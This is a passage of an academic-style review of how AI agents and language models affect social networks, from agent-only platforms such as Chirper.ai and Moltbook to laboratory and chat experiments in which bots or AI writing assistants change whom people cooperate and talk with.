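On some platforms, all the users are agents interacting as themselves rather than simulating people. On Chirper.ai, which resembles X, a person writes a short backstory for an agent, which then posts, replies and follows others on its own. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts made there by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024.

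The network resembled a human one in several ways. Agents tended to follow others whose posts were already similar to theirs, and about 43% of follows were mutual, which is typical of human networks. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, found that agents also followed others who used similarly masculine or feminine language. Clustering was higher than in randomised networks, which points to close local groups.

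Connected agents on Chirper.ai grew more alike over the year, which Hashemi and Macy take as evidence of social influence. But Fadaei and colleagues note that the platform changed its underlying language models around July 2023, and a change affecting many agents at once could make connected agents more alike without any influence between them. When they tested separately for influence on gendered language, allowing for changes common to all agents in a given week, they found it only between weeks 33 and 48.

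Political assortativity was 0.13 on Chirper.ai and 0.58 in a human network, which suggests that agents paid less attention than people to politics when choosing whom to follow. Yet a separate polarisation score was higher for agents, at 0.78 compared with 0.33–0.42 for people. This is probably because 84% of the 1,988 agents in this analysis leaned liberal. If they had followed one another at random, about 74% of ties would still have joined agents on the same side. Assortativity corrects for this imbalance, but a score that does not can be high on any platform where most users lean the same way.

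Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a discussion site similar to Reddit, where agents post and people can only watch. Meta acquired it in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). The paper also cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control", so some of the posts may have come from people.

At any given moment, Moltbook looks much like a human platform. A few accounts attract most of the activity and popularity, according to studies reviewed in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the network has much higher modularity, meaning it divides more clearly into communities, than randomised networks with the same number of ties per agent. However, Moltbook's communities were more equal in size than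 expected by chance, and agents with many ties interacted mostly with agents that had few.

The resemblance disappears over time. Moltbook can have high modularity every day, but its communities reshuffle almost entirely overnight, scoring 0.0015 on a scale where 1 means identical membership from one day to the next. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents ignored feedback, did not adapt to those they talked to and produced no lasting leaders. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that weekly shifts in the meanings of words followed a pattern beyond chance on Reddit, but not among the agents.

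Many agents also posted without joining a conversation. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) examined 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from late January to early May 2026. Nearly nine times as many agents posted as commented. Negative posts attracted 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, but only 30% of replies to negative messages were negative, while 53% were neutral. Ben chaabane and colleagues had expected a similar result, because developers train language models to be polite and avoid escalating disputes. People aren't trained this way, so their quarrels could easily go differently.

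Chirper.ai and Moltbook offer little direct evidence about human communities because almost all their users are agents. They are more useful for suggesting what habits agents might bring to a platform they share with people. Agents like those on Chirper.ai might reinforce groups of similar accounts, while those on Moltbook might calm arguments but be unreliable friends.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

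*Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated friendships with people's accounts of their own. The researchers based personas on 100 Americans who had rated in a survey how many of their friends and family were Democrats or Republicans, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Five language models then chose friends for each persona. By varying the instructions and repeating the process, the researchers produced 1,000 networks. Of these, 332 fell within the range of real friendship networks on five measures, including clustering and modularity.

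However, the models often got the political make-up of people's contacts wrong. Two Llama models and the larger of two Qwen models gave Democrats and Republicans too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. The largest errors exceeded one point on the five-point scale. Mistral and the smaller Qwen model generally gave people, even Republicans, too few Republican friends.

Part of the excess separation may come from the survey question, because people choose their friends but not their relatives. That would not explain why Republicans had too few Republican friends. Even in two realistic-looking networks with nearly the same assortativity, the same person could have very different contacts.

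Making a network's structure more realistic could make its contacts less accurate. When the language model considered one possible friend at a time, only 2% of networks passed the structural test, compared with 80% when it considered 50 at once. Yet for several models, the one-at-a-time method produced political contacts closer to those in the survey. Tonin and colleagues did not test GPT-4o-mini, but their results are a reason to doubt that real users would sort themselves as strongly as Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users did. Newer language models may do better, although the larger models that Tonin and colleagues tested were not consistently closer to the survey.

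Simulations may be more reliable for simple, short-term reactions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a test with 13,835 agents in which adding verified news to feeds increased engagement with news. A comparable study of people found an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. Reacting to a post is a simpler decision than choosing whom to keep as a contact for months, so this agreement may not extend to simulations of communities.

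Language models also tend to drift towards agreement or particular positions. When Gu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to simulate a vaccine network, its main communities moved closer together, while the real ones stayed apart. Bu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that began with conflicting beliefs converged on established facts or scientific consensus. A simulated dispute may therefore end in agreement because of how developers trained the model, even if people would have gone on arguing.

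This drift can be hard to distinguish from a social process. When Gu and colleagues showed simulated users news of severe reactions to vaccines, average opinion became more favourable to vaccination. They attribute this to a pro-vaccine majority that responded by defending its view. A language model that tends to avoid criticising vaccines could produce the same result. Running the simulation with several models would help separate the two explanations, but if the models share this tendency, only a comparison with real people would reveal it.

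## Laboratory experiments in which bots introduce or separate people

Simulations can only suggest how people would react if software kept offering to rearrange their contacts. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested this on 1,024 people playing for money. The participants, recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, played anonymously in 64 groups of 16. About 30% of the possible ties existed at the start, so a typical person had ties to four or five other people (their human neighbours).

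### The game and the offers

Everyone began with $1 and played 30 rounds of a public-goods game without knowing when it would end. In each round, a player chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Cooperating cost the player 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents, while defecting cost and gave nothing.

Suppose Carla has five neighbours and three of them cooperate. She receives 30 cents from them whatever she does, and cooperating costs her 25 cents, so she gains 30 cents if she defects and only 5 cents if she cooperates. But if she and all her neighbours cooperate, she gains 25 cents, and if they all defect, she gains nothing.

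After each round, players saw what their neighbours had chosen, and the game picked about six pairs of people at random. One person in each pair could break the tie between them, or create one if they had none, without the other's consent.

In three-quarters of the groups, each person also had a tie to a bot. Some of these bots gave the person an extra, optional chance in each round to change a tie with someone else in the group. Depending on the condition, the bots offered random changes, new ties to people who had just cooperated, or the chance to cut ties with people who had just defected. Each condition had eight groups.

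| What the bots offered | Cooperating at the start | Cooperating at the end | Change per round in the odds of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% | −13% |
| Random changes | 67.2% | 68.1% | −4% |
| New ties to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% | −12% |
| Cuts to ties with defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% | +9% |

The last column is based on regression estimates in the supplement to *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*. These estimates use every round instead of only the first and last, which is probably why the column shows a slight decline for random offers.

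Cooperation finished 43 percentage points higher in groups where bots offered people the chance to cut ties with defectors than in groups without bots. Only about 11 of those points came from aiming the offers at defectors, because random offers alone held cooperation at about 68%. Bots that made offers raised the share of pairs that could change in a round from 5% to 16%. The groups offered cuts also happened to start with the lowest cooperation, so some of their rise may be recovery from an unlucky first round, but they finished well above the starting level of every condition in the table.

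The money that the bots gave away doesn't explain the rise in cooperation. In two other conditions, bots made no offers and either cooperated in every round or copied their human partner's previous choice (tit-for-tat). Cooperation declined in both conditions almost as fast as it did without bots.

### Why cutting ties worked

Shirado and Christakis found that people were more likely to cooperate when a larger share of their neighbours did, and less likely when they had more neighbours in total. Cutting a tie to a defector both raises the share of cooperators and reduces the number of neighbours. If Carla drops one of her two defecting neighbours, the share of cooperators around her rises from 60% to 75%, and cooperating costs her 20 cents instead of 25. If a bot introduces her to another cooperator instead, the share rises to only 67% and the cost increases to 30 cents.

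Introductions could also harm the person to whom someone was introduced. The bots offered introductions to everyone, including defectors, so a defector could connect to Carla because she had cooperated. Only half her neighbours would then be cooperating, and she would be paying to support one more person who gave her nothing.

Cooperators formed clusters only in groups whose members were offered the chance to cut ties. As the clusters grew, cooperators came to earn more than defectors, which never happened in the other conditions. Shirado and Christakis call this "decentralized ostracism", since players decided for themselves whom to drop. Players sorted themselves by behaviour, and many also changed how they behaved.

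The cuts made the network less dense at first. After a couple of rounds people began adding ties, and by the last round density was about the same as in groups without bots. With eight groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but density did recover from its early drop. Measurements from the first few rounds alone would have suggested that the community was starting to fragment.

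Everyone kept a tie to a bot, so the rise in the cooperation rate to 79.4% can't be explained by the cuts removing isolated defectors from the count. Only players with no neighbours would have been left out, because they had no choice to make.

Most participants did not know that bots were present. In eight extra groups, Shirado and Christakis told people which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them, and offers to cut ties still raised cooperation. They did not run this test with introductions or random offers.

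A bot's label may matter more when people can choose whether to deal with it. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a public-goods game in which three people played with a bot that the researchers labelled as human or AI. The group's behaviour predicted how much people cooperated, while the label did not. But in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players chose partners for agreements, and those labelled AI fared worse than those labelled human. Users of real platforms can also choose whether to deal with bots, because they can block them.

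### One bot that both cut and introduced

In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis added one bot, with five ties, to each of eight groups. If one of the bot's neighbours defected, the bot replaced that tie with one to someone who had cooperated. If a neighbour cooperated but still had a tie to a defector, the bot offered to cut that tie. It offered to introduce a neighbour to another cooperator only when everyone connected to that neighbour was cooperating.

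This one bot significantly improved cooperation compared with groups without a bot. In the later rounds, more than half of its interventions were introductions, and it had moved to the edge of the network. Introductions failed badly when bots made them from the first round, so they seem to work only after a group has mostly dealt with its defectors.

Shirado and Christakis credit the bot's ability to adapt. But they did not test a single bot that only cut ties, so the early cuts might have been enough without the later introductions.

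### A planner that kept defectors connected

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) found a way to raise cooperation without shutting defectors out. They trained a neural network, which they call a social planner, to recommend ties in a 15-round version of the game with the same payoffs and 16 players per group. The planner had access to the whole network of ties and everyone's latest choice, and players could reject its recommendations. Because it was not a member of the group, it was closer to a recommender than to a social bot.

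Real groups play too slowly for this kind of trial-and-error training, so McKee and colleagues first built simulated players whose behaviour matched data from people. They trained the planner on these simulated players for up to 50 million rounds. They then tested it on 208 people in 13 groups and compared it with three alternatives.

| Recommendations | Cooperating at the end |
|---|---|
| None, so ties stayed fixed | 42.8% |
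| Random changes | 57.0% |
| A fixed rule that separated defectors from cooperators, then connected cooperators | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 77.7% |

Cooperation averaged 69.5% at the start across these conditions, so it rose only with the trained planner. The planner almost always recommended ties between cooperators and cutting ties between defectors. Early in the game, it introduced many defectors to cooperators, but later recommended cutting more of those ties.

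The planner gave defectors fewer ties without sorting them into groups of their own. A typical defector ended up with a few neighbours, nearly all cooperators. Cooperators made up 96.7% of the network's well-connected core, and defectors made up 61.2% of its periphery. Assortativity was close to zero, at −0.06, compared with 0.10 under the fixed rule.

Under the planner, defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so financial punishment can't explain why cooperation rose. McKee and colleagues suggest that people cooperated because they wanted to be fair or to conform. Small neighbourhoods may also have helped, because cooperating cost 10 cents a round with two neighbours and 50 cents with ten.

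The planner's strategy differs from ostracism partly in its timing. McKee and colleagues rewrote the strategy as a simple rule based on players' choices and the round number. This rule had a 4.8% chance of recommending that a cooperator and a defector cut their tie in the first round, and a 72.2% chance by the last. Defectors therefore had time among cooperators before most of the cuts came. In another 14 groups, the rule worked about as well as the neural network.

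Groups with the planner also became unusually dense, and in several of them everyone was tied to everyone else. Density did not cause the cooperation. When McKee and colleagues reproduced that density while ignoring players' choices, cooperation fell, and when they connected people as fully as possible, it fell steeply.

The fixed rule did much worse than the cuts in Shirado and Christakis's first experiment, where cooperation reached 79.4%. The comparison is inexact because the rule also connected cooperators with one another, no bots gave players money, the game lasted half as long, and the players were recruited from a different website. Still, the result shows that separating defectors from cooperators does not reliably raise cooperation.

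### Clusters and barriers without choice

Close-knit groups seem to do little for cooperation if people can't choose who is in them. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 people play a public-goods game on fixed networks that ranged from separate cliques to random ties. The shape of the network made no significant difference to how much people contributed. A clique protects cooperators only if it keeps defectors out, and these players could not exclude anyone.

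Bots might separate people just by occupying positions between them. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) analyse this mathematically for bots scattered at random through a fixed network. Even bots that neither give nor take anything reduce contact between cooperators and defectors, which helps cooperation. But too many bots also keep cooperators from clustering. In the main example, cooperation peaked when bots filled about 40–50% of the network.

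Fu and colleagues also calculate the share of tit-for-tat bots needed before cooperation becomes more common than defection in the long run:

minimum share of bots = (k × cost / benefit − 1) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of neighbours each person has, including bots. In Shirado and Christakis's first experiment, the cost was half the benefit and k began at about 5.4, which gives a minimum of 39%. Bots made up only about 18% of a person's neighbours, which may be why the tit-for-tat bots didn't help. The comparison is rough because people in the experiment could change their ties.

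### Bots that carry ideas across a group

An agent can also connect distant parts of a group without creating any ties between people. In *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024) studied this with 1,875 people in 125 groups of 15. Players had 25 rounds per game to search for a target word among 20,000 nouns. Words closer in meaning to the target generally scored more points, and players saw their neighbours' latest words and scores.

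In some games, each of two bots picked a word that its neighbours had entered and sent it to the other bot, which showed it to its own neighbours. If the neighbours had entered "cat", "dog", "rat" and "desk", a most-similar bot would pick "cat", because it is closest in meaning to the rest. A least-similar bot would pick "desk", and a random bot could pick any of the four.

Groups did better than people working alone, but no type of bot improved overall results over groups without bots. The most-similar bot had an advantage only in easier versions of the game, where fewer misleading words carried high scores. In those versions, typical words were often good ones, so passing them on spread useful information. Even then, the bot improved the average guess but did not significantly improve the best one.

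Ueshima and colleagues warn that such a bot "could also aggravate ideological correlations in a narrow circle of people". They did not test this. Their most-similar bot took a typical word from one part of the network and showed it in another, regardless of what the people there were thinking, so it did not match like-minded people. The warning applies to an agent that introduces people because they already agree, as friend suggestions on real platforms may do.

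Bots can also help a group by disrupting it. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) gave 4,000 people a puzzle in which everyone had to pick a different colour from their neighbours. The ties were fixed, and each of the 230 networks had 20 positions. When bots held the three best-connected positions and chose a random colour 10% of the time, the median solution time fell from 232 to 103 seconds. Their random choices freed people from arrangements that nobody could improve by changing only their own colour. Bots that never chose at random, or did so 30% of the time, made no significant difference.

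### When separation helps

The best amount of contact depends on what a group is trying to do. For a group estimating an unknown number, it can help if some members don't hear the others. Suppose the true value is 60 and two people guess 40 and 80. Each is wrong by 20, but their average is exactly right. If they talk and both settle on 50, each is closer to the truth than before, yet their average is now wrong by 10. The general rule is:

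squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks*, used this rule to study algorithms that change who sees whose estimates. One algorithm stops the two people with the most extreme estimates from seeing anyone else's, but shows their estimates to people in the middle. Their simulations and online experiment showed that changing these connections can make a group more accurate, but the effect depended on people's initial estimates.

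In the cooperation games, separation helped because it protected people from neighbours who took without giving. Players cut ties because of how their neighbours behaved, and a defector could become an attractive neighbour again by cooperating in the next round. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a game about sharing a common pool of resources. The trained planner temporarily gave less to players who kept everything for themselves, and players ended up with roughly equal gains.

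Higher clustering or assortativity does not by itself show that an agent has harmed a community. It would help to know what people are sorting by and whether those excluded can return. Someone cut off for defecting can return by cooperating, which costs a few cents, but someone cut off for their politics would have to change their views or hide them. Political separation may also leave people hearing fewer reasons to doubt their own side. Shirado and Christakis caution that bots which make groups very close-knit might increase groupthink and echo chambers.

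The players in these experiments were strangers who knew one another by labels such as "j2" and spent about 24 minutes together, so dropping a neighbour did not end a friendship. Real communities are also much larger than 16 people, and their members care about more than money. The games had no parties or other political identities, so they did not test whether people would accept an introduction to an opponent or cut off an ally who behaved badly. Experiments on political discussion, in which people move between groups as they talk, come closer to that situation.

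The bots also had perfect information about who had defected. On a platform, software would have to infer whether someone was abusive, joking or merely unpopular, and a mistake could cause a person to lose their friends. Shirado and Christakis did not test how accurate a bot's information needs to be.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the idea of a trained planner to larger networks, but all the players are simulated. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) notes that large network experiments have mainly used simple bots instead of advanced language models. The bots in Shirado and Christakis's games could offer to cut a tie but could not argue for it, whereas a language model could explain to a player why she should drop a neighbour, or persuade the neighbour to cooperate.

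## Experiments with language models in group discussion

In the chat study by Huq and colleagues, a language model suggested what people might write, but the people chose whom to talk to.

The main experiment had 557 participants in 60 online sessions, or about nine per session. Participants first rated seven statements about American politics, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and Covid-19 restrictions, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The people in each session then discussed the topic that divided them most. They talked in small chat groups for four rounds, and after each round they could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

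The researchers randomly assigned 20 sessions to each of three conditions. In one, people wrote without help. In the other two, GPT-4o suggested a message every time someone in the group posted, and participants could send, edit or ignore it. Self-focused help drew only on the participant's own opinion, which the model was instructed to reinforce "even if it is divisive". Group-aware help also drew on the other members' opinions, and the model was instructed to use a cooperative tone. For someone who opposed stricter immigration rules, a self-focused suggestion dismissed "fear-driven narratives". When the same person was in a group that disagreed with them, a group-aware suggestion acknowledged that children's safety mattered and added that migrants could enrich the community.

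### Who ended up talking to whom

In this experiment, two people had a tie if they were in the same discussion group. With group-aware help, assortativity by opinion fell by an average of 0.135 over the four rounds. In a session split evenly into two camps, that fall would mean that about seven fewer of every hundred ties were between like-minded people.

| Measure | Change per round without help | Difference with self-focused help | Difference with group-aware help |
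|---|---|---|---|
| Assortativity | +0.017 | −0.010 (p = 0.608) | −0.056 (p = 0.004) |
| Opinion distance between groups | +0.108 | +0.184 (p = 0.004) | −0.060 (p = 0.350) |
| Opinion distance within groups | −0.029 | −0.047 (p = 0.206) | +0.068 (p = 0.070) |
| Discussion partners per person | +0.358 | +0.185 (p = 0.028) | −0.031 (p = 0.712) |

The p-values are the probabilities that chance alone would produce differences at least that large. Self-focused help had no detectable effect on assortativity, but the groups' opinions moved apart nearly three times as fast as they did without help. In an earlier abstract, Huq and colleagues wrote that self-focused help led to "greater stance-based clustering". The distance between groups supports that claim, but the assortativity result does not. The abstract of the November 2026 version describes segregation under self-focused help as largely unchanged.

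A small example shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose one group has three supporters of a policy and one opponent, while another has one supporter and three opponents. Assortativity is 0, and the groups differ by 50 percentage points in their share of supporters. Then the opponent and one supporter move from the first group to the second. The first group now has two supporters and no opponents, and the second has two supporters and four opponents, so the gap widens to 67 points. But assortativity falls to −0.07, because most ties are now inside the large mixed group.

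Something similar may have happened with self-focused help. People gained discussion partners faster than without help, while the number of groups hardly changed, which suggests that group sizes became more uneven.

Participants rarely changed their stance, so the fall in assortativity came mostly from less sorting by stance rather than from persuasion. The groups did not fragment, since participants gained discussion partners in every condition.

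The published intervals suggest that the two kinds of help differ from each other, although comparing each with no help does not prove it. The gap between their assortativity trends is 0.046 per round, a little over twice its standard error. With 20 sessions per condition, the size of the effect remains uncertain. The interval for group-aware help runs from a fall of 0.017 per round to a fall of 0.095.

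### Did warmer messages hold mixed groups together?

Huq and colleagues think that group-aware help made conversations more positive, which kept people with different opinions together. There is good evidence that it made conversations more positive, because the researchers assigned the help at random. On a scale of tone from −1 to 1, messages were 0.136 more positive with group-aware help than without help, and 0.048 more positive with self-focused help. AI suggestions made up 37.0% of messages in the group-aware sessions and 45.1% in the self-focused ones, and people sent almost all of them unedited. In group-aware sessions, even the messages people wrote themselves became slightly warmer.

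The second half is much weaker. About a third of participants left their group after each round, and neither kind of help changed that rate detectably. Any effect must therefore lie in where people went. To test whether tone mattered, Huq and colleagues used each group's messages to predict how varied its opinions would be in the next round. Their estimates imply:

effect of warmer tone on next round's variety = −1.267 + 0.042 × messages in the group

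Warmer conversation predicted more variety in the next round only when groups exchanged more than about 30 messages. Groups without help exchanged about 17 per round, and group-aware help did not significantly change the group total. At 17 messages the effect is −0.55, so in a typical group warmer conversation predicted *less* variety. The estimated increase in the effect per additional message, 0.042, is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.082.

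A second analysis, of whole sessions, gives more support to the idea that tone explains the effect. Once it accounts for the amount and tone of conversation, group-aware help has no detectable direct effect on later assortativity (p = 0.683). This does not show that tone carried the whole effect. Showing that would require an estimate of the indirect path from help through tone to assortativity, which the published results table does not include. Huq and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not control the intervening steps. People who already meant to stay together may have written more warmly for that reason.

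The help may have reduced assortativity by keeping conversations positive. Without help, people wrote less positively the further their opinions were from their group's. Group-aware help removed nearly all of this decline. Self-focused help removed almost as much, though that result was not statistically significant, so the effect on tone doesn't readily explain why only one kind of help reduced assortativity.

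In another 20 sessions, 154 people received no AI suggestions but saw a constant on-screen reminder to acknowledge others' points, look for common ground and be cooperative. Their messages became slightly more positive, but assortativity stayed about the same. Huq and colleagues infer that people need ready-made wording as well as good advice. The reminder may also have been too weak, since it improved tone only about a quarter as much as group-aware help did. These sessions were a separate, later experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to receive either the reminder or AI suggestions.

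### Agents as members of the network

In Huq and colleagues' sessions, every message came from a person's account, regardless of who or what wrote it. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, instead gave agents their own positions in a five-by-five grid. Each of the 25 positions began with a statement on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Fourteen began with the claim that it does and 11 with the claim that it doesn't, with the two sides in opposite halves of the grid.

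At each turn, a participant read statements from neighbouring positions, picked the one the group would be most likely to accept, and rewrote it. A new participant then took over the position. After eight rounds, the researchers had a language model score each statement as 1 (red meat causes these diseases), −1 (it does not) or 0 (neutral). They measured polarisation by the variance of the scores.

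| Network | Runs | Final variance | Correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok-4-Fast agents only | 21 | 0.36 (average) | 0.33 (average) |
| Half people, half Grok agents | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The mixed network finished with the least disagreement, and Gaubert and colleagues suggest that agents may bridge opposing views. They call the results preliminary, and each network with people in it was run only once, which is very little evidence. The effect size they report for the agent-only networks implies that single runs had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so agent-only runs would often finish above 0.45 or below 0.20.

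The variance was also low because, by the end of the mixed run, no statements denied the link between red meat and disease. Eighteen statements of one remaining kind and seven of the other would give a variance of 0.20. The two kinds were also in separate patches of the grid, which is why neighbours resembled each other so closely. Gaubert and colleagues treat that resemblance as agreement. In a network of friends who had chosen one another, it could equally be a sign that similar people had connected, but the fixed ties in this experiment ruled that out.

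The researchers also asked participants what the group would accept, rather than what they themselves thought, and chose red meat as the topic to avoid strong existing views. The experiment therefore measures which statements remain after repeated retelling. This may be weak evidence about whether people who disagree about abortion or immigration would come closer to agreement.

### People surrounded by artificial users

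In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) had 122 participants each spend ten minutes on a private copy of a site resembling X. The only other users were 30 artificial ones, which had been debating a universal basic income. GPT-4o-mini wrote their posts in advance, so they did not reply to participants. Half the participants saw a hostile debate and half a moderate one. Each participant's feed favoured supporters, favoured opponents or was balanced.

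On five-point scales, participants rated the hostile debate as more emotional than the moderate one (3.58 compared with 2.44) and more driven by group identity (3.00 compared with 2.59). They also noticed less doubt in the hostile debate. These results mostly confirm that the agents followed their instructions, which called for emotional language and strong assertions in the hostile debate. The identity ratings record how participants saw the debate and don't show that anyone became more attached to a side. Opinions about basic income did not change significantly.

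Participants followed an average of 1.8 artificial users. Those whose feeds favoured opponents of basic income followed somewhat more, but the difference between feeds was not significant (p = 0.078). These engagement figures appear to cover about 137 people, more than the stated 122. Because participants were following software, the experiment cannot show whether a hostile setting changes ties between people.

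The clearest change in behaviour was that people commented less in the hostile debate, writing an average of 0.28 comments compared with 0.77 in the moderate one (p = 0.012). If hostile agents made people comment less on a real platform, friendships that depend on public conversation might weaken. But Donkers and Ziegler warn that most of their participants held moderate views, and people who seek out political arguments may react differently.

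### How much depends on the prompt

The same language model can affect a group differently depending on its prompt, the written instructions that developers give it. Huq and colleagues used GPT-4o for two kinds of help, with the same interface and much of the same prompt. One version of the prompt asked for firmness, while the other asked for cooperation and included the other members' opinions. Because these two differences occurred together, the experiment cannot show which one mattered. Testing a cooperative prompt without the other members' opinions would help to separate their effects, and such a prompt would raise fewer privacy concerns.

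In 21 further runs with no people, Gaubert and colleagues changed only the task, telling the agents to choose and revise statements according to their own opinions instead of the group's likely view. Average final variance was 0.57, compared with 0.36 under the original prompt (p = 0.019). The correlation between neighbours barely differed, at 0.38 and 0.33. The prompt therefore affected how much the agents disagreed but had no clear effect on how much similar statements clustered together. A company that told its agents to be agreeable for commercial reasons might reduce the range of views on its platform without intending to.

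However, prompts do not give developers full control. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, report that language models shifted the direction of posts on contested topics even when told to preserve the original meaning. The underlying paper, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, combines tests of several families of models with a mathematical analysis of how the slant could spread. It includes no observations of groups of people using the tools. If one assistant edited everyone's posts with the same slant, the effect might resemble that of the one-sided bots in Fraiman and colleagues' model, which moved a divided population in one direction without first uniting it.

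A slant of this kind would be hard for users to notice if they accept suggestions as readily as Huq and colleagues' participants, who left 96.3% of the suggestions they sent unchanged. Participants who used suggestions heavily also sent more messages overall, so a slanted assistant could supply a large share of the messages even if most people rarely used it.

### Mediators and rephrasing assistants

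Earlier experiments tried to improve discussion between people who could not choose whom they talked to. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In about two-thirds of the pairs, GPT-3 suggested ways for one partner to rephrase their messages. The suggestions restated the other person's point, acknowledged that their view was legitimate or made the wording more polite. People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

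The assistant mainly benefited the partner who did not have it. Among pairs that received at least one suggestion, these partners rated the conversation four percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect and hear out their political opponents, and about six points more willing if the chat lasted long enough for all four planned suggestions. Only 44% of participants were in chats that long, so the larger figure applies to the more persistent pairs. Chats with the assistant did not change participants' views on gun laws more than ordinary chats did.

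Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) aimed for agreement as well as understanding in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. In small groups, usually of five, people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system showed the group those with the broadest predicted support. Members ranked these statements and privately wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used the criticisms to revise it.

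Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were trained participants who could earn a bonus, not professional mediators, and they did not get a round of criticism to work with.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement like this:

group agreement = percentage who agree − percentage who disagree, ignoring the sign

On a scale where a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points and an evenly split group scores 0, agreement rose after AI mediation but not after people simply exchanged opinions. Support for the majority position grew, which can raise this score, although the revised statements did incorporate criticisms from the minority. By contrast, *DeliberationBench* (2026) found no evidence that one-to-one chatbot conversations narrowed the differences between Democrats and Republicans, as organised deliberative polls had done.

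Later tests in live groups have had mixed results. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 879 people decided in groups how to allocate money to charity. Participants preferred having an AI facilitator and felt more included, but consensus did not increase significantly and participation did not become measurably more equal. The facilitators also shifted some of the groups' decisions. These results may differ from the Habermas Machine's because Tessler and colleagues trained their system specifically to write statements that a whole group would endorse, and used it to replace open discussion, whereas a facilitator's messages in a live chat compete with everyone else's.

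Agents can also bring people together without mediating. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and agents tried to settle on similar descriptions of what they saw. When agents made up 12.5% of a group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups. When the share of agents was higher, people adapted to the agents' way of writing. Groups with few agents and groups with many reached a similar level of consensus, so one could not tell from that level alone whose language had prevailed. The game was about wording, though, and people may change how they describe something more easily than they change their political beliefs.

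### Whether the gains lasted or changed any ties

Argyle and colleagues contacted their participants again nearly three months later and found no evidence that the effects had persisted. They note that this is common after brief contact between opponents, and that lasting effects may need continuing help. An alternative is to teach people how to have difficult political conversations. Brigham Young University's *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Democratic Skills* describes later AI tools from the university that coach people as they practise.

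Tessler and colleagues surveyed people's positions immediately before and after discussions of about an hour, so the rise in agreement they found is a short-term result. It also provides little evidence about social ties, because members of the mediated groups wrote to the machine and never to one another. Two people could endorse the same statement on the voting age and remain strangers. The pairs in Argyle and colleagues' study did talk to each other, but the researchers chose who met whom and mainly measured ratings and attitudes.

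Of these experiments, only Huq and colleagues' let people choose their human contacts repeatedly, and it found a real but brief effect on ties. The last measurement came just after the fourth round, when participants had made their final choice of group but had not yet talked in it. The assistant was available throughout, and if mixed groups depend on it to keep the tone friendly, they might separate soon after it is switched off. People might also think less of a friendly exchange if they learned that a model had written the other side of it.

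Huq and colleagues point out that workplaces and families limit people's freedom to change groups, so better messages there might affect how much colleagues or relatives talk without changing who belongs to the group. They also caution that keeping people together is not always desirable, because some people leave to escape harassment. To find out whether an assistant can help people form lasting friendships across a political divide, researchers would have to remove it after some weeks and record who still talks to whom.

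## Field experiments with automated accounts on real platforms

Users of a real platform may have friends and a reputation to lose, unlike strangers in a laboratory. Researchers have released bots among them since at least 2010, and one of the earliest experiments began by accident.

### Bots that suggested new contacts

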